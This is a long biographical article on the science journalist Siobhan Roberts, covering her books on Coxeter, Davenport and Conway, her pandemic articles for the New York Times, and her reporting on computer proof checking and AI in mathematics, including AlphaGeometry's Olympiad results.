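# Siobhan Roberts, biographer of mathematicians and New York Times writer on mathematics and AI

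## Who is Siobhan Roberts, and how did a history graduate come to write about mathematics?

Siobhan Roberts is a Canadian science journalist and author from Belleville, Ontario, who writes mostly about mathematics and mathematicians. She has published biographies of the geometer Donald Coxeter, the wind engineer Alan Davenport and the mathematician John Conway. She also writes regularly for the New York Times, where her subjects since 2023 have included what artificial intelligence can do in mathematics and how mathematicians are responding to it.

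In 2017 Siobhan Roberts received the communications award of the Joint Policy Board for Mathematics, which represents four American societies of mathematicians and statisticians. The award honours outstanding work in communicating mathematics to non-mathematicians, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Siobhan Roberts Receives JPBM Communications Award*. This recognition from specialists means more because Roberts never trained in the field. "I don't have any formal background in math or science", she said in MathTango's *Math-Frolic Interview #33* (2015), a blog interview in which she also described how she got started.

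### From a coin toss to Coxeter

Roberts told MathTango that in high school she took every mathematics and science course she could, as well as all the arts courses. Mathematics was her worst subject by far. She flipped a coin to choose between the sciences and the arts, and ended up with a history degree from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. She completed a graduate degree in journalism at Ryerson University in Toronto in 1997.

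Roberts lists the jobs that led her to journalism on her website. She worked in a bakery and as a barista, spent two summers scraping and painting old houses, and managed a pick-your-own strawberry patch in Prince Edward County, where she got a lot of reading done when it rained. She then spent a couple of years as a curatorial assistant in a museum, cataloguing wax anatomical models that she remembers as "frightful", and a couple more as a researcher and production coordinator in documentary film. The museum and film jobs look most like preparation for her later work, since both involve finding out where things came from, and she went on to write and produce a television documentary about Coxeter.

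Roberts's first newspaper was the National Post, the Toronto daily that Conrad Black then owned, where she started as an intern and became a reporter and features writer. She found some of the stories her editors liked to assign both too conservative and too silly, so she learned to keep her own ideas under way as an excuse to turn them down. One of her ideas was a story about the Archimedes palimpsest, a medieval prayer book whose makers had scraped the works of Archimedes off the parchment and written over them. Christie's had auctioned the book, and around 2000 the Walters Art Museum in Baltimore was restoring it. The subject would have suited a history graduate, since the mathematics came in a damaged book with a chain of owners. Roberts credits the story with bringing the arts and the sciences back together in her writing.

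She went looking for more of the kind and typed "Toronto geometer" into Google. The results were all about Coxeter, who was 93 at the time. She wrote a feature on him for the newspaper, then a magazine profile, then sold a biography, which was how she became a freelancer. Luck obviously played a part, but she had searched for a person near her newsroom rather than a theorem, and much of her later work also starts with somebody she can go and talk to.

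The magazine profile, "Figure Head", ran in Toronto Life and won a National Magazine Award, one of Canada's annual prizes for magazine writing. A biographical note from about 2007, Leonardo's *Siobhan Roberts*, describes a Toronto freelancer whose work tries to reconcile "the two cultures", the novelist C. P. Snow's name for the gulf between science and the arts. Her other award-winning subjects were more varied than that suggests. Roberts names four:

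- the "river of dust" at the National Archives in Ottawa;
- a visit by the FBI to the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which has the highest level of biological containment;
- the hope of physicists at the Perimeter Institute in Waterloo that crisis and paradox would produce a revolution in their field;
- Coxeter's final journey, to a geometry conference in Budapest.

Only the Coxeter piece is about a mathematician. Roberts had established herself as a magazine writer on science and institutions before mathematics became her main subject.

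Roberts still had to get the mathematics right. Asked whether the experts intimidated her, she told MathTango that she was "shameless" about her ignorance. She asks many questions that may sound stupid, often repeating them, until she has what she calls a "semi-coherent intuitive understanding". Then she checks the facts and corrects the nuances that she "inevitably got wrong". The method depends heavily on this final check. It can give a writer a sound picture of an idea, but not the ability to judge a proof herself, and it requires an expert who will answer the same question many times. Conway, by her account, was extremely generous with his time. She presumably has less time for this process when writing to a newspaper deadline.

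### Room to write books

Roberts got much of that time with Conway through stays at the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. She went there as a Director's Visitor for 2007–08 and kept going back. The Institute's *Siobhan Roberts* lists seven stays. Conway taught nearby at Princeton University, so the visits put her within walking distance of him for years. She sat with him in an alcove off the mathematics department's common room while he talked. John Nash, the mathematician known for his work on game theory, would wander through and peer over to see what they were doing. Roberts told MathTango that she never found the nerve to introduce herself and ask Nash a few questions.

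The connection continued after the Conway book. According to the institute's page, she is also writing a biography of the logician Verena Huber-Dyson and, with the mathematician Helmut Hofer, a book inspired by the life and work of Andreas Floer.

Roberts held a fellowship at the Leon Levy Center for Biography, part of the City University of New York's Graduate Center, near the end of her work on Conway. She was there in March 2013, when she wrote an essay on elegance in science for the Literary Review of Canada. According to her contributor's note there, *Siobhan Roberts*, she was finishing the biography for publication in 2014. It appeared in 2015, after more than five years of work. Few freelancers can spend that long on one subject, and the two institutions must have done a lot to make it possible.

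Roberts also wrote shorter pieces in the years around the book. Her own list of her articles includes pieces for the New Yorker's website, Quanta and Nautilus between 2015 and 2018, often about individuals, including Claude Shannon, who founded information theory; Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy logic; and the geometer Maryam Mirzakhani. From late 2018, most of the listed articles are for the New York Times. She wrote there about the physics of crumpled paper, a laboratory that treats knitting as a form of programming, and proposals to rearrange the periodic table. By the start of 2020 she was a familiar name in its science pages and practised at explaining quantitative ideas to general readers.

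### Eight articles on the pandemic

The coronavirus suddenly made such ideas useful to the public. Roberts published "Flattening the Coronavirus Curve" on March 11, 2020, "The Exponential Power of Now" two days later, and "You Can Help Break the Chain of Transmission" on March 19. She published five more articles by December 20, including one on uncertainty and another on how epidemiologists think. The last was on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which each player gains by acting selfishly, although both would do better by cooperating.

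Roberts accurately describes these eight articles as "a contribution to" the 2021 Pulitzer Prize for public service. The prize went to the New York Times as a newspaper, not to her individually. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2021 Pulitzer Prizes* (2021) names no individual reporter in that category. It commends the paper for, among other things, having "filled a data vacuum", which helped governments, hospitals and businesses prepare. Deccan Herald's *Pulitzer Prizes focus on Covid-19 pandemic, law enforcement coverage* reported that many departments of the newspaper shared the award.

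"The Swiss Cheese Model of Pandemic Defense", from December 5, 2020, is a good example of how she works. The technical idea comes from the study of accidents. James Reason, a cognitive psychologist, set it out in his 1990 book *Human Error*, after a decade that included the Challenger explosion, the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl disaster. An organisation has several defences against catastrophe, each with weak points, like the holes in a slice of cheese. An accident happens when the holes in successive slices line up.

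In the article that The Irish Times ran as *The Swiss cheese model of Covid-19 defence*, Roberts first presents the slices as familiar measures: distancing, masks, hand-washing, testing and tracing, ventilation and government messaging, with vaccination to come. She then introduces Reason's work on disasters, followed by Ian Mackay, a virologist at the University of Queensland who had seen a small version of the picture on Twitter and thought it could use more slices. Mackay redrew it with collaborators and went through many versions, asking his followers for criticism. The result soon circulated in more than two dozen languages.

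The rest of *The swiss cheese model of pandemic defense* is an edited email exchange in which Roberts asks short, plain questions and Mackay answers them. Mackay lists the holes in one slice, the mask: a loose fit, an uncovered nose, a single layer of cloth, a loose weave, an unfiltered valve, and unwashed hands afterwards. The picture also includes a "misinformation mouse" that gnaws new holes. Mackay says it represents the loud, confident non-expert who persuades people that some layer is useless. Roberts closes by asking how to make the model stick, and Mackay compares adopting the new precautions to learning a new phone's operating system.

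The article leaves out the arithmetic. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so three layers that each stop half of all infections together let through one in eight. More layers lower that figure, but never to zero. Mackay makes the same point with the example of a pedestrian who looks both ways and crosses with the lights but can still be hit by a speeding car. Julie Gerberding, an executive at the drug company Merck whom Roberts quotes near the top, speaks of an "impenetrable barrier", which the model doesn't support. The layers probably aren't fully independent, since someone who has stopped believing in masks may well have given up on distancing too. Readers can get some of this from the mouse without learning probability theory.

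### Computing, and a residency among mathematicians

In 2021 Roberts was senior editor for computing at MIT Technology Review, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology owns. The magazine's speaker biography, *Siobhan Roberts*, describes her as "writing about computing (among other things)". Her own list of that year's work includes articles on algorithms that mathematicians were using against gerrymandering, on *E. coli* bacteria that solved a maze by dividing up the computation, and on Youyang Gu, a data scientist who had become a star of pandemic forecasting. Another article made the case for ensemble models of Covid-19, which combine the forecasts of many models.

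The post gave her a regular reason to report on computer science. In April 2021 she wrote about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, more than two years before her first big Times article on AI and mathematics. She still wrote for the Times, whose magazine published her profile of the applied mathematician Ingrid Daubechies in September 2021. The last Technology Review article that Roberts lists dates from December 2021, and by March 2022 she was writing for the Times again.

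Roberts next went to the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute (SLMath) in Berkeley, California, where research mathematicians gather for semester-long programmes. The spring 2024 issue of its newsletter, *17 Gauss Way*, announced her as the institute's first journalist-in-residence. She would spend up to four months there, talk with the mathematicians, give a public talk, lead a workshop on communicating science and write at least three articles about mathematics. To avoid a conflict of interest, none of the articles could be about SLMath.

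She started that summer, and the fall issue of SLMath's *17 Gauss Way* (2024) mentions two of the resulting Times articles. One is a conversation with Vicki Abeles, the director of *Counted Out*, a documentary about mathematics and democracy that SLMath had screened in July. The other is an obituary of Richard Hamilton, who introduced the Ricci flow, a procedure that gradually smooths out the curvature of a space and later made it possible to prove the Poincaré conjecture. Many of the institute's seminars that semester involved the Ricci flow, so Roberts had researchers who built on Hamilton's work close at hand. The film is a mild example of a gap in the rule against writing about the institute, which doesn't cover subjects that the institute presents to its guest.

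During the residency, Roberts also advised mathematicians on how to explain their work. In October 2024 she gave her public talk, "The Art & Science of Writing About Math", and ran workshops for the institute's members. These included a discussion of recommended reading on October 31, according to SLMath's *The Art and Science of Writing About Math* (2024). An SLMath abstract lists "her trajectory from history major to math journalist" as a topic, along with a behind-the-scenes look at writing about mathematics for the Times.

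### Four terms

Roberts's later reporting relies on four terms. A *proof* is a chain of reasoning that establishes a mathematical statement beyond doubt. A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language precise enough for a computer to process. A *large language model* is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, including attempted proofs, which may sound fluent but be wrong. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems.

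## What do her biographies say, and how were they received?

Roberts's three biographies are about men who liked to think with physical objects. Donald Coxeter worked with cardboard models and angled mirrors, Alan Davenport put model towers in a wind tunnel, and John Conway explained mathematics with ropes, dice and coat hangers. This must have helped Roberts, who needs an intuitive picture before anything else, because she could see and handle some of what she was describing.

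### Coxeter's mirrors

*King of Infinite Space: Donald Coxeter, the Man Who Saved Geometry* came out in 2006, three years after Coxeter died at 96. Coxeter's main subject was polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, such as a polygon in two or a cube in three. A polytope is regular if its corners, edges and faces all match. Leaving aside star shapes, there are five regular polytopes in three dimensions, six in four, and only three in each dimension after that. The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli worked this out in the 1850s. Coxeter found Schläfli's writings in a Vienna library in the summer of 1928, according to MacTutor's *Harold Scott MacDonald Coxeter*, and used the ideas in his doctoral research.

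Coxeter used mirrors to describe the symmetries of four-dimensional shapes, which are easier to understand than the shapes themselves because nobody can see in four dimensions. If you stand two mirrors on a table so that they meet at 60 degrees and put a coin between them, you will see six coins, counting the real one. Reflecting the coin in one mirror and then in the other turns it through 120 degrees, twice the angle between the mirrors, so doing this three times returns it to where it started. In general, two mirrors that meet at 180/*m* degrees show 2*m* coins, and repeating the double reflection *m* times returns the coin to its starting position. A Coxeter group is the set of all movements generated by reflections in a collection of such mirrors, with one number *m* for each pair.

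A Coxeter diagram records the arrangement of the mirrors, with a dot for each one. Two dots have no line between them if their mirrors meet at right angles, a plain line if the angle is 60 degrees, and a line labeled with the number *m* if the angle is sharper. The three mirrors that generate all 48 symmetries of the cube are drawn as three dots in a row, with a 4 on one of the two lines. A diagram for eight mirrors in eight dimensions is hardly more complicated. By 1933 Coxeter had counted and specified the possible kaleidoscopes in any number of dimensions, according to science.ca's *Donald (H. S. M.) Coxeter*.

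### Did he save geometry?

Roberts argues that Coxeter kept this visual kind of mathematics alive when algebra was more fashionable. His opponent in the book is Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out in the 1930s to rebuild their subject from abstract foundations, with very few pictures. At an education conference in 1959, one of them, Jean Dieudonné, shouted "Down with Euclid! Death to triangles!", according to *King of Infinite Space* in University of Toronto Magazine. Roberts's web page for the book says Coxeter's greatest achievement was "to almost single-handedly preserve the tradition of classical geometry".

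Newspapers, mathematics journals and the history of science journal *Isis* reviewed the book. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in the Washington Post, called it a "long-overdue treatment" of Coxeter's life. Branko Grünbaum, who worked on polyhedra and tilings, recommended it "in warmest terms" for the Mathematical Association of America (2006) and accepted most of its argument. But he dated the decline of what he called intuitive geometry to the first third of the twentieth century, when heavier mathematical tools drew people into topology and into algebraic and differential geometry. Bourbaki only formed in the mid-1930s, so the group can't have started the decline, though it may well have made it worse. Geometry in the wider sense was also flourishing throughout, so Coxeter rescued at most a single branch.

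Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in a 2006 blog review of the book that Bourbaki and Coxeter "ended up having a lot in common". Coxeter groups became a main topic in Bourbaki's later textbooks. A reader of the blog added that the chapters on them may be the best Bourbaki ever published, and even include an illustration. Another reader, D. Eppstein, found it odd that Roberts had put the German mathematician David Hilbert on the side of the formalists, since Hilbert co-wrote *Geometry and the Imagination*, a classic of visual geometry. A third thought she was right, because Hilbert believed in working from axioms.

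These objections still allow a smaller and probably better claim, which Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, made in *The Geometer as Hero* (2006), his review for the Globe and Mail. He wrote that Coxeter "helped to save" classical geometry from near extinction as a research subject. Coxeter did so partly by producing work that algebraists turned out to want. The claim that he did it "almost single-handedly" is hard to defend, and even sympathetic readers doubted that the rescue would last. Grünbaum thought that intuitive geometry was fading again in much of the academic world. He quoted Roberts's account of how Toronto didn't replace Coxeter with another classical geometer when he retired. Rosenthal reports that Coxeter, who had meant to leave the university his mansion, quickly rewrote his will.

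In the discussion under Woit's review, Roberts wrote that Coxeter's students were all very talented but hadn't come near his stature, and she guessed that a young geometer of his kind might end up at Pixar or Microsoft, with geometry as a subsidised sideline. She also defended a quotation in the book, in which the physicist Amanda Peet proposes that string theory become "a faith-based initiative". A reader named Tony Smith had compared the quotation with Peet's web page and concluded that Roberts had distorted Peet's views. Roberts replied that Peet had made the remark as a joke, during questions at a public session of a 2005 conference in Toronto, and pointed to the Times report of the event. Smith apologised and ordered the book.

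### The book as a book

Grünbaum and Rosenthal were both sympathetic reviewers. Grünbaum had co-written an obituary of Coxeter, and Rosenthal's e-mail server was named after Coxeter. Rosenthal still had the most detailed complaints. He objected that Roberts spends two pages on why John Rockefeller founded the grant programme that sent Coxeter to Princeton, twice tells the story of the mathematician Solomon Lefschetz dismissing Coxeter's research as "trivial", and presents Bourbaki as a real person on page 13 but doesn't explain until page 120 that he was a committee. She opens with Coxeter's last conference, in Budapest in 2002, which Rosenthal thought would have made a touching finale but, as a first chapter, would appeal only to existing fans. Roberts had won a magazine award for writing about that journey, so she presumably knew the material was strong and wanted it at the front.

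Rosenthal liked the scholarship better, although he found the detail overwhelming at times. Paul Brown, reviewing *King of Infinite Space* for Leonardo, counted 127 pages of appendices and endnotes out of 386, and enjoyed many of the notes. Danny Yee wrote in his 2008 review that geometry is probably the most accessible part of mathematics, but that Coxeter's work is still too technical to present in any depth to a general reader. Roberts mostly conveys what the ideas are like and who used them, including the artist M. C. Escher, whose later drawings took inspiration from Coxeter's diagrams. According to the blog Stuff in the Attic (2007), the book is seldom urgent or approachable, but "at times it's quietly invigorating".

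Roberts portrays Coxeter mainly through his diaries, which he kept for more than 75 years. She told University of Toronto Magazine that he proposed to his wife in a graveyard and stood on his head every morning before breakfast. In old age he admitted that his work had kept him from loving his wife as fully as he should have. Rosenthal wished the book had more moments like that.

Roberts was making a film about Coxeter at the same time. She had filmed him in Budapest, and in 2004 she interviewed mathematicians at a Toronto conference on his legacy. The documentary, *The Man Who Saved Geometry*, dates from September 2009. Roberts wrote and produced it for TVOntario, Ontario's public broadcaster. That year the Mathematical Association of America gave the book its Euler Book Prize for expanding the public's view of mathematics. Specialists had already trusted her to write the Royal Society's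 official 2006 memoir of Coxeter with Asia Ivić Weiss, one of his former students.

### Davenport's wind tunnel

*Wind Wizard: Alan G. Davenport and the Art of Wind Engineering* (2012) is about a Canadian engineer who worked out how to test the effect of wind on a building before it was built. Trees, hills and houses make wind near the ground slower and gustier than wind higher up, but tunnels for testing aircraft produce a smooth stream of air. In the 1960s Davenport set up a long tunnel with a rough floor at the University of Western Ontario to reproduce natural wind around his models. He used a model's swaying to estimate how often the finished tower would move enough to alarm the people in it, and its designers could then stiffen it, reshape it or add dampers. He worked on the World Trade Center in New York, and his laboratory later tested the Sears Tower in Chicago and the CN Tower in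 Toronto. Engineers could also use the tunnel to find a stable shape for a bridge deck, because a steady wind can set a deck twisting until it tears apart, as happened at Tacoma Narrows in 1940. The book won the Canadian Society for Civil Engineering's W. Gordon Plewes Award for work on the history of the profession.

### Conway's games

Roberts met John Horton Conway while researching Coxeter, and in 2006 she described Conway on Woit's blog as the man many people considered Coxeter's spiritual successor. Conway was born in Liverpool in 1937, made his name at Cambridge and moved to Princeton in the 1980s. *Genius at Play: The Curious Mind of John Horton Conway* appeared in 2015, when he was 77.

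His best-known invention is the Game of Life, which has no players once it has started. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead. A cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all the cells change together at each step:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A live cell with any other number of live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Any other dead cell stays dead.

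In a row of three live cells with no others alive, each end cell has one live neighbour, so both ends die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. No other dead cell touches more than two, so the rest stay dead. After one step the row has become a column, and by the same reasoning the second step turns it back into a row.

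```
start      step 1     step 2
. . .      . # .      . . .
# # #      . # .      # # #
. . .      . # .      . . .
```

This pattern, the blinker, repeats forever. Other patterns move across the grid, and with a big enough arrangement of them the game can carry out any computation that a computer can. Conway grew to hate the game because it overshadowed the rest of his work. Colin Beveridge's *Genius at Play, by Siobhan Roberts* (2018) opens with Beveridge's admission that he had let the game overshadow Conway's other work in a short biography of him.

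Conway was prouder of discovering the surreal numbers and the Conway groups. The surreal numbers include all the ordinary numbers, as well as infinite numbers and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. He discovered them by analysing the last stages of games of Go. The Conway groups describe the symmetries of a remarkably dense way of packing spheres in 24 dimensions.

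### A witness who liked an audience

Conway had no intention of letting Roberts write his biography, but his ego changed his mind, according to Thean (2016) in *A Mischief-Maker's Games in Math and Life*. Roberts then interviewed him many times and shadowed him at conferences and workshops around the world. He gave her full access, though according to Roberts's page on the biography he would occasionally grumble, "You're not going to put that in the book. Are you?!?"

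When writing about Coxeter, Roberts could check stories against three-quarters of a century of his diaries. Conway kept no archives, so she combined oral history with journalism, as the Publishers Weekly review of *Genius at Play* observes. Much of the evidence for his life therefore came from Conway himself, a performer who had been polishing his stories for decades.

One of her solutions was to give Conway his own typeface in the book, which he uses when he breaks in to explain some mathematics, tell a story or simply interrupt. Readers can easily see whose word a story rests on. Roberts also slightly distances herself from his claims in her own sentences. In the prologue, which a Princeton newspaper excerpted, she writes that Conway "claims never to have worked a day in his life" and "purports" to have piddled the time away.

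In *Siobhan Roberts's "Genius at Play"* (2015), a post on The Page 99 Test, a blog that asks authors whether page 99 is typical of their book, Roberts described a passage that shows how she checked Conway's claims. It concerns what may be Conway's favourite word, "floccinaucinihilipilification", the habit of estimating something as worthless. Roberts looked it up and found that he had recited the Oxford English Dictionary's definition nearly word for word, and that his story of its origin, as a schoolboy's joke at Eton in about 1730, "checks out as well". Conway also "reckons" that it is the longest word in the dictionary, and she let that stand, although it has 29 letters and the dictionary includes a 45-letter word for a lung disease. The slip is harmless, but it means that "he reckons" can cover a boast she could easily have checked, and a reader can't tell how many others she left alone.

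Roberts is better at explaining why Conway boasted. He always maintained, "publicly anyway", that his games and his petal-counting were worthless for practical purposes. Roberts links this to his *annus mirabilis*, around 1970, when he found the Game of Life, the surreal numbers and his group. Until then he had feared that other mathematicians would think his trifles worthless, and only afterwards did he feel free not to care. "Now I was Midas", he told her. This reading is convincing, although this period lasted more than a year. Conway announced the group in 1968, and the public first heard of the Game of Life in October 1970.

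### How reviewers took it

Reviewers of the Conway biography disagreed mostly about its structure. Publishers Weekly found it "delightful, if scattershot". A blogger who called it the best biography he had read in a while argued in *genius at play* (2015) that no normal narrative, like the one Roberts had used for the "straitlaced" Coxeter, could convey what Conway was like. The Maclean's review, *The lonely life of a unique genius*, was less enthusiastic, describing Conway as "profiled at incredible length, mostly in his own words". Plus magazine's *Genius at play* (2017) describes the same quality as a virtue, saying that reading the book felt like entering a collaboration with Conway.

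The Aperiodical (2015), a mathematics blog, said the book lacked plot. Its reviewer imagined a Hollywood version and found no big emotional struggle like John Nash's. So many other geniuses appear in the book that the reviewer began to wonder whether Conway was so special after all. Hardly anyone accused Roberts of flattery, the usual danger when a subject is alive and cooperating. Plus thought she had shown him "warts and all", and to Beveridge he came across as magnetic, brilliant, childlike and "often jerkish".

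Mathematicians paid attention to the book. Joseph Mazur's review (2016) filled four pages of The Mathematical Intelligencer. In Nature, the number theorist Michael Harris praised the "virtuoso juggling" with which Roberts varies her pace and mixes memories and "implausible digressions" with long stretches of mathematics that he found exact and understandable. His words come from the publicity that Hoopla, a digital library service, prints with the book, and publicity can quote selectively. Princeton's blurbs for the Coxeter biography, for example, quote Rosenthal as saying that it "offers poignant looks into Coxeter's soul", but his review said "occasionally offers". Harris's "implausible digressions" might read less kindly in context, but he clearly praises the mathematics, and that counts for a lot because Roberts has no training in the subject.

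The book made the longlists for two Canadian non-fiction awards, the RBC Taylor Prize and the BC National Award. The Joint Policy Board for Mathematics then gave Roberts its 2017 communications award, in the category for expository and popular books.

### New editions and unfinished books

Conway died of complications from Covid-19 in April 2020. In October 2024 Princeton University Press, which had published *Wind Wizard*, brought out new editions of the other two biographies, so it now publishes all three. *Genius at Play* kept its title, but the Coxeter book became *The Man Who Saved Geometry: The Multidimensional Mind of Donald Coxeter*. The old title was a phrase from *Hamlet*, and Grünbaum had thought it rather strange. The new title is clearer and matches the film, but it is also the most doubtful claim in the book.

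Roberts is working on two books, and her Institute for Advanced Study page gives no publication date for either. Pantheon is to publish her biography of Verena Huber-Dyson, who worked on the connections between logic and group theory, the study of symmetry, and died in 2016. The other book, written with Helmut Hofer, is *The Floer Jungle: Charting the Development of a Theory*. Andreas Floer, who died in 1991 at the age of 34, invented a way of studying spaces by counting certain curves and surfaces in them, and several branches of geometry now depend on it. His theory is much harder to picture than a kaleidoscope or a row of blinking cells, but Hofer worked with Floer and helped develop it, so this time Roberts has a co-author who can judge the proofs.

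## How did she come to report on artificial intelligence?

Mathematicians can't always judge their own proofs, and this problem led Roberts to write about computers years before she wrote about AI. In the spring of 2015, a few months before *Genius at Play* came out, she published an article about Vladimir Voevodsky of the Institute for Advanced Study, who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky had confirmed that the main theorem of an important paper he co-wrote in 1990 was false.

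### The case for checking by computer

Roberts recounts in her Nautilus article *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be* that another mathematician, Carlos Simpson, had pointed to a possible mistake in 1998, but Voevodsky remained convinced for years that the result was right. He and his co-author had proved the claim in all the difficult cases but never checked the simple one, where it fails. It was one of only two errors in about 60 papers, but Voevodsky was frightened because he thought readers seldom check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles ones they know. He estimated that mathematical work is 5 percent insight and 95 percent self-verification. He gave up a promising new project because he couldn't be sure of getting it right.

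Voevodsky turned to a proof assistant. Once the software accepts a proof, people don't need to reread every line, but they still have to read the definitions and the statement, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. This limit came up again in 2024, when AI systems attempted Olympiad problems that people had translated for them.

Voevodsky's other argument in the article was about honesty. A mathematician who fears that a rival will publish first leaves out some details. Others take that as normal and leave out a few more, and their students learn the habit in good faith. Voevodsky found that working with the software made even his handwritten proofs more careful.

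Roberts also talked to mathematicians who disagreed about how much to rely on computers. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University lists his computer as a co-author and expected rigorous proof to become obsolete. Conway said, "I prefer to think." Edward Frenkel of Berkeley welcomed computer checking but thought that discovery depends on insights that computation alone can't supply.

The standfirst, "Computers can't invent, but they're changing the field anyway", presents Frenkel's opinion as fact. Editors usually write these lines, so Roberts may not have chosen it. The claim that computers can't invent was safe enough to print in 2015, but it is wrong now. Computer checking has held up much better, and it later became a way to catch errors made by AI systems as well as by people.

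### Knuth, bots and a hunch about vision

Roberts's next articles on computing were mostly about people. In December 2018 the Times ran "The Yoda of Silicon Valley", her profile of Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*. Knuth told her that computer scientists used to worry that nobody was listening to them, and that he now worried too many people were. "Who's a Bot? Who's Not?", from June 2020, was about how hard it is to tell automated social media accounts from human ones.

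Her first substantial article about a new idea in AI was "Geoffrey Hinton Has a Hunch About What's Next for AI", written in April 2021 while she was an editor at MIT Technology Review. Hinton's hunch was a design for computer vision called GLOM. People see a face as a whole with parts, such as a nose, which has nostrils. The parts are arranged differently in every picture, but a neural network's wiring is fixed, so it can't build a new diagram of parts and wholes for each one.

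GLOM would divide the picture into small patches and give each patch several lists of numbers, one for each level of description. A patch on the nostril would have one list for the nostril, another for the nose and a third for the face. The network would adjust the lists repeatedly, nudging each towards similar lists in other patches and towards agreement with the levels above and below it. Eventually all the patches on the nose should share one nose list, and all the patches on the face, including the nose, should share one face list. These "islands" of agreement would show which parts belong to which wholes, without changing the network's wiring.

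Hinton began his paper on GLOM by admitting that it didn't describe a working system. GLOM didn't become the basis of later AI, and Roberts's later articles are about other kinds of systems. In May 2023 Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence relates to human intelligence, as Sara Brown reported for MIT's business school. In a later interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said his mission was to warn people rather than do more research. Roberts's 2021 article appeared near the end of Hinton's time as a researcher, when he was promoting a new theory.

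### "A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too"

The Times published this article on July 2, 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's public release. Roberts began with Euclid, whose proofs relied on readers to see that the steps "clearly follow". Twentieth-century mathematicians replaced that intuition with formal rules, which made it possible to translate proofs into computer code. She presented AI as the latest of these disruptions.

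The boldest forecast in the article came from Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who had left Google for a start-up. In 2019 he predicted that within a decade a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems. In 2022 he moved the date up to 2026. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, wasn't interested in using AI himself at the time but talked about it because he wanted his students to realise how much their field would change. He told Roberts he didn't oppose the technology if people used it thoughtfully to support human understanding.

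Most of the other people she quoted were already experimenting with machine assistance. Many had met that February at a workshop on machine-assisted proof in Los Angeles. Terence Tao, the lead organiser and another Fields medallist, said that mathematicians had only begun to worry about AI in the past couple of years, and that discussing it openly broke a taboo. Jordan Ellenberg, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, preferred to ask what machines could do for mathematicians rather than to them.

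Much of the article is about proof assistants, as a shortened version on an Indian news site, *Who will tell Euclid?* (2023), shows. Roberts explained that the proof assistant Lean used symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules of logic, whereas the machine learning behind ChatGPT picks up patterns from data and can't guarantee that an answer is right. Lean could also be tiresome, flagging steps it couldn't follow so often that people called such software a "proof whiner". Heather Macbeth of Fordham University found this feedback useful in teaching, because students learned at once which line of their homework was wrong. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University said that checking her published proofs this way had made her understand them well enough to "explain it to a really dumb computer".

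Michael Harris of Columbia University was more troubled. The beSpacific blog post *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* reproduces a passage in which he worries that mathematicians and the technology and defence industries may want different things, and notes that a military contractor had sent a speaker to a national workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, who worked with Google DeepMind, also wanted more discussion. He adapted a line from George Orwell's essay on the atom bomb to say that deep learning would probably affect everyone profoundly within five years.

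Several of these people have since experienced the change directly. In October 2025 Ellenberg, Williamson and three other mathematicians were using AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes programs and gradually improves them, to study certain networks of card shuffles. They asked it for intervals in these networks that scored highly on a measure of complexity. When they studied the resulting code, they found that some of the intervals formed enormous higher-dimensional cubes, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Williamson said the structure had been in front of their noses for 50 years. Venkatesh told the magazine he still worried that mathematicians would lose direct experience of understanding. The logician Jeremy Avigad, who had explained Euclid to Roberts, now took it as established that AI could prove research-level theorems. In *Mathematicians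 in the Age of AI* (2026), he urged his colleagues to keep up.

### Two articles about the Olympiad

On January 17, 2024, Roberts published "A.I.'s Latest Challenge: the Math Olympics", about AlphaGeometry, a system that Trieu Trinh had developed over four years while working on his doctorate, partly at Google. The title refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students.

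AlphaGeometry combines the two kinds of AI that Roberts had described the previous summer. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from the facts of a problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again. Suppose a triangle has equal sides *AB* and *AC*, and the task is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. The model adds *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* now have three pairs of equal sides, so they match exactly, and the angles at *B* and *C* are equal.

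The model learned where to put such points without seeing any human proofs. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, used the engine to work out what followed, and trained the model on the resulting 100 million theorems and proofs. They then tested the system on 30 geometry problems from Olympiads since 2000, translated into a specialised language.

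| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with GPT-4 suggesting additions | 15 |
| The engine with human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 of the 25 problems using only logic and algebra. It solved the other 11 with help from the specially trained language model.

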